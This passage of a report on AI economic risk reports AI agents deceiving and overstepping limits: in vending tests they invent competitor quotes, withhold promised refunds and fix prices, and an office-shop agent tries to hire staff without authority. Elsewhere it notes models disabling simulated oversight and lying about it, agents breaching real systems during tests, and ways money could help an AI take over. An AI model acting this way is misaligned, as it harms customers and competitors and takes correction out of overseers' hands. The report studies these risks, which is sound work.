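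Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. The rise appeared even within the riskiest subjects, so it wasn't only because people had begun to discuss more personal matters. The researchers don't know the cause. New models may have contributed, or users may have become more willing to reveal their troubles. Users may also have submitted fewer ratings about simple mistakes as the models made fewer of them, which would make the remaining problems look more common.

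The exact rates are uncertain. The AI's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95 percent of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and rating a "moderate" case "severe" would still count as within one level. Severe cases are so rare that if the AI wrongly marked one conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would produce a rate of 0.05 percent, about two-thirds of the 0.076 percent in the table. Harm could also be more common than the table suggests, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never go back and say so.

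The study doesn't measure whether people are losing influence over society. By its definition, someone who lets Claude write a break-up message may be disempowered even though his influence over the economy hasn't changed, while an accountant who loses her job to AI isn't disempowered if she understands exactly why and opposes it. Sharma and colleagues suggest the two could be connected, because if people who defer to AI outcompete people who don't, important work could come to reflect human values less and less. Testing this would mean following decisions inside companies and governments over time, whereas the study covers single conversations with one company's chatbot. Software development, the largest use of Claude in the sample, also had one of the lowest rates.

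The study offers some evidence for Christiano's concern about measurable targets. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, but less often when they had acted on the advice and shown regret. A developer who trained a chatbot only to earn approval could therefore make it worse for the people who approve of it. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, which score possible answers during training, and found that it neither strongly encouraged nor strongly discouraged answers with potential for disempowerment.

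### Ordinary automation or lasting loss

Earlier technologies also eliminated some kinds of work and made others more valuable. After the computer revolution, employment and real wages eventually grew strongly, though some workers gained much more than others. If AI follows the same course, the evidence over the next several years should differ from what a lasting loss of human influence would produce.

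| | Ordinary automation | Lasting loss of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Firms hire fewer people for automated tasks, and workers find other jobs | Losses spread to experienced workers, and little new work appears |
| Income | The labour share settles or recovers as the economy adjusts | The labour share keeps falling, and few people own the capital |
| Government | Most revenue still depends on people's work | Governments can pay their bills without it |
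| Decisions | People can overrule AI at a reasonable cost | Overruling AI is ruinous, or nobody has the skill to do it |

Current jobs data fit the first column. Young people have found it harder to enter some occupations, while most workers have kept their jobs and pay. This is only modestly reassuring, because in some models of automation, wages hold up until machines can do nearly everything.

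The decline in junior hiring could also lead from the first column to the second. Rost and Stephany ask how firms will produce experienced workers if AI does the tasks on which beginners used to learn. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the same problem leaves too few people who can check what AI produces. Such a shortage might not appear for ten years, when the trainees firms aren't hiring today would have become supervisors. Firms could avoid it by training juniors on harder work, and some American software employers already ask for more experience and problem-solving ability in junior roles.

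None of the employment figures measures whether an AI is misaligned. A company may stop hiring because its software does what it was asked to do, and another may keep all its staff while its AI secretly deletes complaints to raise its satisfaction score.

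## Misaligned AI agents acting in markets

An AI agent that runs a shop can raise profit by finding cheaper suppliers, but also by promising refunds and never paying them. If it withholds $1,000 in refunds each month and the shop loses $300 in monthly profit because some of those customers stop coming, the shop is still $700 a month ahead. Fixing prices with a competitor or breaking a contract can also raise profit, and an owner who judges the agent only by profit will reward it for all of these.

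Competition can spread this behaviour. The owner of an honest shop sees a rival's higher profit but not its unpaid refunds, and switches to the same software. The developer sells more copies and trains the next version on what worked. Hendrycks expects this kind of selection to favour selfish AIs throughout the economy.

Like the delivery company's agents, a shop's agent that cheats customers is misaligned in the narrow sense only if its owner wanted it to treat them honestly.

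### High prices without an agreement

Economists first studied this with programs much simpler than language models. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had competing programs set prices repeatedly using Q-learning, a method in which a program tries different actions and gradually favours those that have earned the highest rewards. The programs couldn't communicate and weren't told to keep prices high, but they consistently learned to charge more than competitive prices. If one program cut its price, the others punished it for a while and then gradually went back to cooperating. The result also held when the number of sellers changed or when sellers had different costs.

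It was unclear whether this could happen in practice, because Q-learning programs need long and costly training and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models don't need that training, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in a similar market for 300 rounds. Before each round, each agent saw its costs, recent prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written in the previous round. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise long-run profit, but didn't suggest colluding or mention that its competitor was also a computer.

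If each unit costs $1 to make, the number of units that firm 1 sells in this market is

100 × e^(8 − 4p₁) ÷ (e^(8 − 4p₁) + e^(8 − 4p₂) + 1)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two firms' prices in dollars. The 1 at the end represents customers who buy from neither. The formula gives these profits per round:

| Situation | Firm 1's price | Firm 2's price | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
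| Both compete | $1.47 | $1.47 | $22 | $22 |
| Both charge what a monopolist would | $1.92 | $1.92 | $34 | $34 |
| Firm 1 undercuts firm 2 | $1.66 | $1.92 | $41 | $20 |

Undercutting earns firm 1 an extra $7 in the first round. If firm 2 responds by cutting its price and both end up at $1.47, firm 1 then earns about $12 less per round than if prices had stayed high. An agent that expects retaliation therefore has a good reason not to undercut, even without an agreement.

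Fish and colleagues ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One set repeated that the agent should protect its profits, and the other mentioned that a lower price usually leads to more sales. A regulator would find nothing in either set that looked like an order to collude. Both sets led to prices above the competitive level, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's.

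The agents' notes helped explain their behaviour. Of 239 sentences that mentioned price wars, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether the notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations to early rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agents then set substantially higher prices. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2, and that similar behaviour occurs in auctions.

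Agents can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products to supply and divided the market between them.

These agents followed their instructions to earn as much as possible over time. The firms gained and their customers paid more. Intent alignment alone wouldn't prevent this. However, if an owner also wanted to obey competition law, their agent could be misaligned without them knowing it. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

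### Training a model to win customers

An agent's dishonesty is easier to classify as misalignment if its instructions tell it to be truthful. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training a model to sell would make it break such instructions. They used two small models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and descriptions of 1,024 electronic products from Amazon.

For each product, a language model wrote competing sales pitches. Another played 20 customers with different personalities, who commented on the pitches and chose one. El and Zou then trained the first model to write more like the winning pitch. In a second method, which they call text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments. They tested the trained models on 1,024 other products and used a separate AI to look for claims that misrepresented the product's description. One pitch said a watch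 case was made of silicone, which the description didn't mention. El and Zou repeated the experiment with election candidates' statements and social media posts about the news.

Their summary pairs a 6.3 percent increase in sales with a 14 percent rise in deceptive marketing. The first figure means that the trained Llama model won about 56 percent of its contests with the untrained version, when equally good pitches would have won 50 percent. The second is a rise from 2.28 to 2.60 percent of pitches, or about three more misleading pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods. These are the results for text feedback alone:

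| Task and model | Gain in win rate | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |

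Dishonesty usually increased, but not in proportion to success. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but sold hardly any better, while Llama's social media posts became more popular and more accurate.

El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions, and participants preferred the trained Llama model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56 percent). False claims can't explain much of that lead. If 2.6 percent of the pitches misrepresented the product, and all of those won instead of half, the win rate would rise by only 1.3 points. Most of the gain must have come from better writing or from exaggeration that the checker didn't count.

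The experiment gives fairly good evidence that training on customers' choices can make a model less truthful despite its instructions, but much weaker evidence that lying increases sales. The increases in deception are small for a single shop but could matter for a large company. A company that sent a million pitches would mislead customers about 26,000 times instead of about 23,000.

### A shop in an office

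In 2025, Anthropic and the evaluation company Andon Labs ran *Project Vend*, an experiment in which a modified version of Claude called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month, with real stock and real customers. Claudius claimed at one point to be a human in a blue blazer. It lost money, and employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a large loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic (2025) used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including records of what it had paid for its stock. The researchers also appointed another AI as its chief executive to impose discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 percent, but the chief executive approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. By the end, the business rarely had a week in which it lost money. Anthropic attributes this to better tools and a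 rule requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, and thinks the chief executive may have made things worse.

Some of Claudius's mistakes could have had legal consequences. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both AIs were ready to agree until somebody told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures trading. When another employee reported shoplifting, Claudius, which had no authority to employ anyone, tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

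Anthropic suspects that many of the problems came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to do business like a friend who wants to be nice, nearly the opposite of a ruthless profit-seeker. The errors mostly cost the shop money, and the two legal errors stopped as soon as a person objected.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in the offices of AI companies and similar firms. AI agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. The machines had taken more than $14,000 in sales, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025*.

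### A simulated year in business

Andon Labs has also tested many models in a simulation, which Epoch AI describes in *Vending-Bench 2*. Each model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a simulated year while dealing with late deliveries and dishonest suppliers. Its score is its final bank balance, averaged over five runs. In a competitive version, called Arena, several models run machines in the same place and can email, trade with and pay one another.

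Models behaved much more harshly in a test reported in TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* than in the office shop. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $8,017, against $5,478 for Google's Gemini 3 and $3,591 for OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.2. Claude agreed to refund a customer for an expired chocolate bar and then didn't pay. According to Futurism, in the competitive version it sold chocolate to desperate competitors at a considerable markup, which is hard bargaining but not dishonest.

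Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", reported in May 2026 that Claude Opus 4.8 showed no detectable deceptive or power-seeking behaviour but earned much less than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Some of the shortfall came from mistakes that an honest shopkeeper can avoid, since Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and often left its vending machine nearly empty. Honesty is a more plausible explanation for its weak bargaining. Opus 4.7 got suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and bluffing may have helped.

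In June, Claude Fable 5 again showed dishonest behaviour. It falsely told a supplier that another distributor had offered a lower price. In Arena, it was the only one of three models to propose fixing prices, and in other business simulations it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* also describes a plan to make a competitor buy their stock from Fable 5, which would then control their supplies and dictate their prices.

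Claude Opus 5, tested in July 2026, averaged $11,182 when it ran the business alone, the highest score at the time. In an Arena round that month, it earned about $7,000 and came second to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which earned about $7,400. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 earned about $3,200. The agents knew that their competitors were AIs, but not which ones. TechFeed, which reported these figures, notes that Anthropic had just described Opus 5 as the least deceptive of its recent models.

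According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented competing quotes when negotiating with suppliers. It joined or proposed schemes to coordinate prices and then broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for the GPT model and one for Kimi. It once recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar arrangements. It refunded customers a total of $8.54 across six Arena runs.

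A broken truce can be good for customers, because the seller who breaks it usually cuts prices, but breaking agreements is still worrying in an agent that signs contracts. The results show that a model's good record in other tests is a poor guide to how it will behave when its only target is a bank balance. They don't show that dishonesty wins, since the model that came first in the July round broke far fewer truces than Opus 5 did.

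### From simulated markets to real ones

Generalising from these tests is risky for several reasons. A real shop that refused nearly all refunds would get bad reviews, complaints to its card company and perhaps a lawsuit. The simulated business closes after a year, so the agent has no reason to protect the business's reputation beyond that. The models might also behave worse because they classify the test as a game in which playing to win is acceptable.

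The instructions matter too. Claudius served colleagues who could talk to it, while the agents in Vending-Bench had to maximise a number. The models also differed, so it is hard to tell whether the harsher conduct comes from newer models, the narrower target or the absence of real people. Researchers could find out by running the same model in the same simulation with an added instruction to obey the law, and then in a real shop.

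The pricing experiments mostly involve two sellers with fixed costs and a fixed pool of customers. In a real market, high prices could attract a third seller, and a large customer could negotiate lower ones. But some real markets have only two or three sellers, and an agent there could observe competitors' prices more often than the simulated agents did.

Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite Adams and colleagues, who found that the share of pricing jobs involving AI had risen more than tenfold since 2010, and that firms that adopted AI pricing then increased their markups faster than others. Collusion could explain this, but the software might also be better at finding customers who will pay more, or growing companies might be more likely to buy it. None of this is a documented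 case of AI agents forming a cartel on their own.

The evidence therefore supports concern about particular kinds of misconduct, such as false claims and coordinated prices, more than it supports any estimate of how common they will be. It also concerns ordinary commercial harm, such as overpaying for chocolate, which a customer can recover from, or a cartel, which a court can break up.

### How money could help an AI take over

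An AI with goals beyond making money could use the same activities to pursue them. Ord's sketch of a takeover includes money and paid helpers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that an AI can't run without computing power, which it could buy with its income.

An AI with money can also pay people to do tasks that require a body, such as installing a server or meeting an official. Claudius clumsily offered to hire the employee who reported shoplifting. The offer was harmless, but it shows that an agent may try to hire someone without permission.

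A company can hold the assets an AI accumulates. It can own property and sign contracts in its own name, and it continues to exist when its staff leave or its software changes. Many American states let people set up limited liability companies without disclosing who owns them, so outsiders may not know who or what controls one.

The last advantage is that others come to depend on the agent. Fable 5's plan to control a competitor's supplies was a small example, since a customer who can't buy elsewhere can't easily object. Owners who depend on a system also can't easily switch it off. Suppose the managers of a medical supplier think there is a 5 percent chance that their purchasing agent is secretly diverting money, and that this would eventually cost them $200 million. The expected loss is $10 million, so they should replace the agent if doing so costs $2 million. But if every order, bill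 and delivery runs through the agent and replacing it costs $50 million, they would lose money on average by replacing it before they were at least 25 percent sure.

Using any of these advantages would leave traces, because banks keep records and employees talk. Courts could also freeze the AI's accounts. An AI that relied on money would depend on the people and institutions that give money its value, at least until it could do without them. An AI that already controlled enough computers inside the company that developed it could skip commerce altogether. Wealth could make a takeover easier to prepare and harder to stop, but it wouldn't be enough by itself if governments still controlled the police and the army.

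### A reason for peace

Despite these risks, Peter Salib, a law professor, and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have argued that AIs should have rights to own property and make enforceable contracts. At present, an AI can't own what it earns, and people can retrain it or switch it off whenever they like, so an AI with goals of its own gains little by leaving people alone. They think these rights would give it something to lose in a conflict and a reason to trade instead.

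An example with invented numbers shows when letting an AI own property could keep it from attacking. Suppose the resources that an AI and humanity could fight over are worth 100 to the AI, and it has a 30 percent chance of winning them. An attack is then worth 30 to it. If it expects people to retrain it next year, peace might be worth only 5, so it attacks. If it could own property and expected to earn 50 by trading, it would do better to keep the peace.

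If the AI becomes powerful enough to have an 80 percent chance of winning, an attack is worth 80, and property rights no longer prevent it. Peace could also become less valuable to the AI if people had little to sell, as the cook did when computing was cheap.

Critics object that property rights for AIs would also speed up human displacement. If AIs can keep their earnings, they can invest them, buy land and outbid people for electricity. Hanson expects most of the money AIs earn to go to their owners, which would limit how much AIs could accumulate, but property rights would remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues' argument also has a gap about how AIs would come to own much of the economy. Property rights would make that easier to explain, because people would have chosen to let AIs own property.

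Both sides could be right about different periods. Giving AIs rights might make conflict less attractive while they are about as powerful as companies, but leave people with a shrinking share of wealth later. Rights also offer some protection if alignment fails. An AI that wanted what people want would be peaceful without property, but if it were allowed property anyway, people would still have to compete with its savings.

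### Companies run by AI and owned by people

Salib and Goldstein's 2026 proposal with the law professor Yonathan Arbel keeps people as the owners. It starts from the problem of identifying which AI did what. In their fictional example, a man lets Claude improve his slow internet connection. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself and consults AIs from several other companies. Three months later, the FBI tells him that his home network has been using other people's connections, including a defence contractor's. Some of the AIs no longer exist, and nobody can establish which of them decided to use those connections.

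Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identification, which connects an AI's action to a responsible person, from "thick" identification, which picks out a lasting agent with coherent goals so that the law can reward or punish it directly. They think the law needs both, because people won't always know what their AIs are doing.

Their solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp:

- **Ownership.** People own it, and a public record shows who they are.
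- **Legal powers.** It can hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name.
- **Management.** AIs run it. The owner gives a secure digital certificate to an AI manager, which can pass on limited permissions to other AIs.
- **Proof.** An action counts as the A-corp's only if it carries the certificate.

If an A-corp bought a lorry, for example, the seller could check the certificate and a court could later trace the purchase to the owner. The owner would also be safer, because the AI could spend the A-corp's money without access to the owner's personal bank account.

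Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to work out for themselves which AIs count as a single agent, so they don't try to settle this in advance. An AI manager that shares control with AIs that have other goals may lose its money and computing power to them, so it has a reason to check which AIs it can trust. A-corps that choose badly will tend to run out of money and close. The survivors should behave like single agents that respond to fines, even if none of the AIs inside them cares about the law.

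The effect of fines would depend on how much the A-corp has to lose. Suppose a fraud earns $100,000 and has a 20 percent chance of discovery. A fine would have to exceed $500,000 to make the fraud unprofitable on average. If the A-corp owns only $200,000, its expected loss is at most $40,000, so the fraud is still profitable. Lawmakers could require A-corps to hold more capital or carry insurance. They could also make owners pay for harm that the owners could reasonably have prevented, as the proposal allows, which would give owners a reason to monitor their A-corps.

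The selection process favours A-corps that guard their resources and share power only with AIs that have the same goals, but it doesn't favour goals that are good for people. An economy full of such companies might be easier to regulate at first, but it might also contain more of the coherent, resource-seeking agents that pose the danger in the standard argument. Arbel and colleagues discuss the related objections that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to stop doing so, and that A-corps might contribute to gradual disempowerment.

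Human ownership is a partial safeguard. An owner could sell or close an A-corp that behaved badly. But like the board in 80,000 Hours' example, the owner might hesitate if the company made a lot of money and nobody else understood its business. The public record would at least let a government see who owned these companies. If the government also required them to publish accounts, it could see how much of the economy they controlled.

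## How economic channels compare with loss of control

Official reports and company policies mostly treat AI's economic effects and loss of control as separate subjects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It lists loss of control as a malfunction, along with unreliable software, and effects on jobs as a systemic risk, along with threats to people's ability to think and decide for themselves.

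The worst outcomes it considers under loss of control include human extinction, which some experts find plausible, while the worst it considers under labour markets is a large fall in wages and employment. The main challenge it identifies for labour-market policy is to help workers without holding back productivity.

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use a similar division into misuse, misalignment and systemic risks. They count mass unemployment as systemic because it doesn't require any AI to behave badly. They also rank risks by severity, and give mass unemployment as an example of a catastrophic risk, which affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but, unlike an existential risk, allows recovery.

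The MIT AI Risk Repository classifies harms by whether people or AI systems cause them, whether they emerge during development or after deployment, and whether anyone intended them. A company that dismisses its staff and an AI that seizes a power station would both do harm after deployment, but people would cause the first harm and an AI the second. Many of the more than 1,600 risks researchers have documented don't fit neatly into a single category.

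### Thresholds for weapons but not for job losses

According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers always to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Developers must also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds societal well-being to this wider list, so a developer could decide to assess economic harm even though it isn't one of the four.

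Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous models. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) reports that leading developers typically test for abilities related to weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists almost the same three areas as points of consensus. Neither this shared list nor the EU's list of four includes a threshold for economic harm, such as a number of lost jobs or a fall in the labour share.

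An economic threshold would be hard to apply before a model's release. A developer can test whether a model helps people make a weapon, but the number of jobs it eliminates depends on its price, employers' choices and how quickly they adopt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that even tests on real work tasks may not reliably predict effects on employment or wages. Another difficulty, Chin points out, is that the ability to do many kinds of work is exactly what customers want from AI. Most precautions would therefore have to come later, when employers and governments decide how to use AI.

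The closest thing to an economic threshold is a suggestion by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, that a tax on AI use could begin once AI companies' profits passed a set level. The tax would cost the companies money but wouldn't stop them from releasing a model.

### Whether the boundary holds

Ordinary business decisions can make loss of control more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes three conditions for it: capable AI, a tendency to use those capabilities harmfully, and a setting that gives the AI an opportunity to do so. Settings are riskier if the AI works with important systems, such as finance or energy, or has permission to make payments and open accounts. A firm that automates its accounts department and dismisses some of its bookkeepers grants such permissions for commercial reasons. If the AI is misaligned, those permissions give it more ways to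 cause harm.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats some economic processes as part of loss of control. It lists the ability to earn or seize money and computing power among the capabilities that could undermine control. It cites two projects, Conway and Moltbook, as evidence that AI agents can already earn money through cryptocurrency transfers to keep themselves running. People may release such agents on purpose, so control could be lost without any AI escaping. Citing Kulveit and colleagues, the Consensus also includes the gradual growth of AI's economic, cultural and governmental influence under loss of control. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) stays closer to the older picture and centres its catastrophic risks on highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities.

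Chin and colleagues, who define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, go further than the Consensus. They think a person or group needs four things to be in control:

- the ability to set goals and to change them;
- a working loop of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting;
- enough means to deal with whatever gets in the way;
- enough agreement between its own goals and those of the people and systems it relies on.

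In the delivery company example, the drivers' union would lose only its means of influencing pay. It could still set a pay target, follow the company's accounts and call a strike, and its members could still agree with one another, but the strike would no longer stop any deliveries. The union would have lost control of its members' pay, although no AI had gained power over it.

This definition makes lost bargaining power a form of loss of control, but it also covers much smaller events. One of Chin and colleagues' examples is an airline chatbot that offered discounts against company policy, and they accept that people could lose control in this sense long before AI. A union defeated by cheap imports in 1980 would qualify, for example. Chin and colleagues therefore ask who has lost control, and at what level. *The Loss of Control Playbook*, which they cite, also considers how severe the loss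 is and how long it lasts. An existential loss would have to be permanent and affect humanity's future as a whole.

Chin's 2025 paper compares sudden and gradual loss of control on seven dimensions, including whether anyone intends the harm, how many agents take part and whether events follow a simple chain. In the sudden kind, one highly capable AI causes the catastrophe fairly directly. The gradual kind is unintended and involves many agents whose effects feed back on one another. In this scenario, AIs that can do many jobs displace workers, who then can't afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy.

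Some of these entries are debatable. Carlsmith allows for a takeover by more than one AI. For gradual loss of control, Chin leaves open in the text whether the AIs must be competent and whether the harm is direct, but marks both as "yes" in the summary table. Some of the historical examples also fit better than others. Chin compares sudden loss of control to the 1973 military coup in Chile, which led to 17 years of dictatorship, and gradual loss of control to the 2010 flash crash. Traders had taken years to automate, which fits a gradual process, but share prices recovered within half an hour.

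*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also maps both kinds of pathway, and distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as end states. In the pathway to acute catastrophe, harm spreads, people fail to stop it, and survivors can't preserve or rebuild enough. In the pathway to disempowerment, people hand over important decisions, lose influence, and then lose every realistic way of getting it back. Handing over decisions doesn't by itself amount to permanent disempowerment, because people may still be able to replace the AI or change the rules. Evidence for one step doesn't establish the others. For example, data on graduate hiring might show that AI displaces workers, but not that they could never regain influence.

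A catastrophe can therefore be both economic and a loss of control, because "economic" describes how it happens and "loss of control" describes the result. A more useful distinction is whether the AI works against people who try to correct it. An AI that takes over does so, whether or not it uses money, but obedient AI that weakens workers' bargaining power does not. An AI with a proxy goal may at first just do the wrong thing, then later resist correction to protect its score.

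### The channels side by side

The table compares the four economic channels with the standard account of takeover. "Misaligned" has its narrow meaning here.

| | Power through commerce | Proxy goals across the economy | Lost bargaining power | Shocks to institutions | Takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs a misaligned AI? | Yes | Usually | No | No | Yes |
| Needs AIs to coordinate? | No | No, but they must share faults | No | No | Only if no single AI is strong enough |
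| Capability required | Can run a business and hide its aims | Does work that people can't check | Cheaper than people at nearly all work | Fairly limited for some shocks | Can overcome governments |
| Warning time | Months or years | Years of small failures, then perhaps one year | Years or decades | Minutes for a crash, years for unemployment | Possibly none |
| Reversible? | Until others depend on the AI | While people can change its targets | While people have votes, property or needed skills | Usually | No |
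| End state | Takeover | Bad government or takeover | Most people powerless, a few owners in charge | Hardship, or a different catastrophe | Extinction or permanent AI rule |
| Evidence | Simulations and small trials | Tests of bad targets, none of lasting harm | Economic models and partial historical parallels | Good for shocks, weak for permanent collapse | Theory, laboratory tests and some real incidents |

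Workers would lose their bargaining power completely only if AI could do nearly all work. Such an AI could also do research, plan strategy and persuade people, abilities that Carlsmith thinks would help an AI gain power. By the time employers no longer needed anyone, society would depend on systems that could probably take over if they were misaligned. The loss of bargaining power would therefore reach that point only if developers had made those systems safe or found other ways to contain them. A takeover might require less capability and so could happen first, since an AI could be excellent at hacking and strategy but unable to lay bricks or care for a patient. Workers could still lose a good deal of influence before either process was complete.

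People would also have more time to recover from lost bargaining power than from a takeover. Irwin and colleagues compare lost bargaining power to Engels' pause, a period from about 1790 to 1830 when British wages stagnated while output per worker rose rapidly. Hand-weavers had too little bargaining power to claim a share of the gains. The pause was long enough to ruin a working life, but people eventually found work in the new factories. If AI left no comparable work, recovery would depend on votes, property and a government willing to share income. The table lists most people, rather than everyone, as powerless because the argument that owners would lose control too is much weaker.

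Whether the AIs would need to coordinate is also disputed. A single AI far ahead of all others wouldn't need allies, but AIs each about as powerful as a company probably would, for the reasons Richard Ngo gave in reply to Christiano. In the proxy-goal channel, similar faults could take the place of coordination. For example, a fraudulent company doesn't need to conspire with any auditing system if they all accept the same forged receipt.

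The entry on warning time for takeover is cautious because a misaligned AI would have reason to hide its plans, but the problem might show up earlier in less capable systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, describes models that disabled simulated oversight when researchers told them to achieve a goal "at all costs", then made false statements about what they had done. Other evidence was more reassuring, as agents still failed at long tasks and models couldn't reliably complete some steps needed for self-replication, such as passing identity checks to rent cloud computers.

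The evidence became stronger in July 2026. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face during a test, apparently to learn how it was scored, according to the evaluation organisation METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Anthropic also disclosed that month that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

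These incidents show that AI agents can enter real systems without permission, which makes step four of the standard argument, the failure of oversight, harder to dismiss. They don't show that the agents were seeking lasting power. If the Hugging Face attack was an attempt to raise a score, it also supports Christiano's concern about measurable targets. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, dated August, still judged that AI capabilities were insufficient for a full loss of control.

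No economic channel has comparable evidence of an AI defying its operators on this scale. But two of the channels don't involve an AI defying its operators, so the lack of such incidents is no evidence against them. Data on the labour share and tax revenue are a better test of those two.

### Estimates for separate pathways

The best-known estimates don't separate these pathways. Ord's one in ten covers unaligned AI in general, and Carlsmith's more than 10 percent covers power-seeking AI whether or not it uses commerce. Critch and the critic of gradual disempowerment separate them but reach nearly opposite conclusions.

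By Critch's figures, a gradual loss of control is at least three times as likely as a takeover by a single power, while the critic considered it about a tenth as likely as the main alternatives. Part of this gap probably comes from definitions, because Critch's figure allows for misaligned AIs and the critic's excludes them. The dispute over whether Christiano's scenarios have a 0.1 or 90 percent chance of ending in catastrophe had a similar problem.

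Estimates of the two risks are hard to combine because they overlap. For example, a forecaster might give AI takeover an 8 percent chance and permanent disempowerment through automation a 6 percent chance. If both figures include the same 4 percentage points for futures in which automation makes a takeover possible, the total risk is 10 percent, not 14.

None of these estimates is sound enough to rank the channels. They are personal judgements that use different definitions and cover different periods, and there is no record of past catastrophes to test them against. Chin and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describe pathways without assigning probabilities. A useful forecast would at least have to specify a date and whether the AIs were misaligned, and count each future only once.

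### Remedies that work against one another

Alignment research would help most against takeover, the use of commerce to gain power, and proxy goals. It could worsen workers' loss of bargaining power by making AI more reliable, since unreliable AI gives employers a reason to keep people. The *2026 Singapore Consensus* describes the safety and security of AI agents as a key bottleneck to their adoption.

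Governments should expect successful safety research to bring some job losses forward. Suppose a clerk costs a firm $50,000 a year. An AI agent costs $10,000, but its mistakes cost another $45,000, so the firm keeps the clerk. If researchers make the agent more reliable and its mistakes cost only $15,000, the firm saves $25,000 by replacing the clerk. This isn't a good reason to leave AI unsafe, since an unreliable agent might do damage that costs far more than a clerk's salary.

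Competition law has mixed effects too. Courts can break up cartels between pricing agents, and a market with many AI developers is less likely to have the same fault everywhere. Dispersed ownership would also spread control of an automated economy among more people. But competition may lead developers to take more risks with safety, and in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, firms automate more when they have more competitors. Strict rules against cooperation could also stop companies from agreeing to slow down. An exemption for safety agreements might help if officials checked that the companies weren't also fixing prices.

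Liability gives owners a reason to monitor their AIs and to avoid agents that cheat customers. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can be difficult to establish who should pay when several agents contribute to a failure. Liability also doesn't help workers whom a company lawfully replaces with reliable machines, and fines can't deter an AI that expects to be stronger than the courts.

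Token taxes address a different problem, the loss of government income as people's work becomes less important. Irwin and colleagues use a formula from Korinek and Lockwood for the largest share of GDP that a government can raise by taxing work:

(1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly the taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 1, a value chosen for illustration, a labour share of 60 percent gives a maximum of 37.5 percent of GDP. At a labour share of 45 percent, the maximum is 31 percent, and at 10 percent it is only 9 percent.

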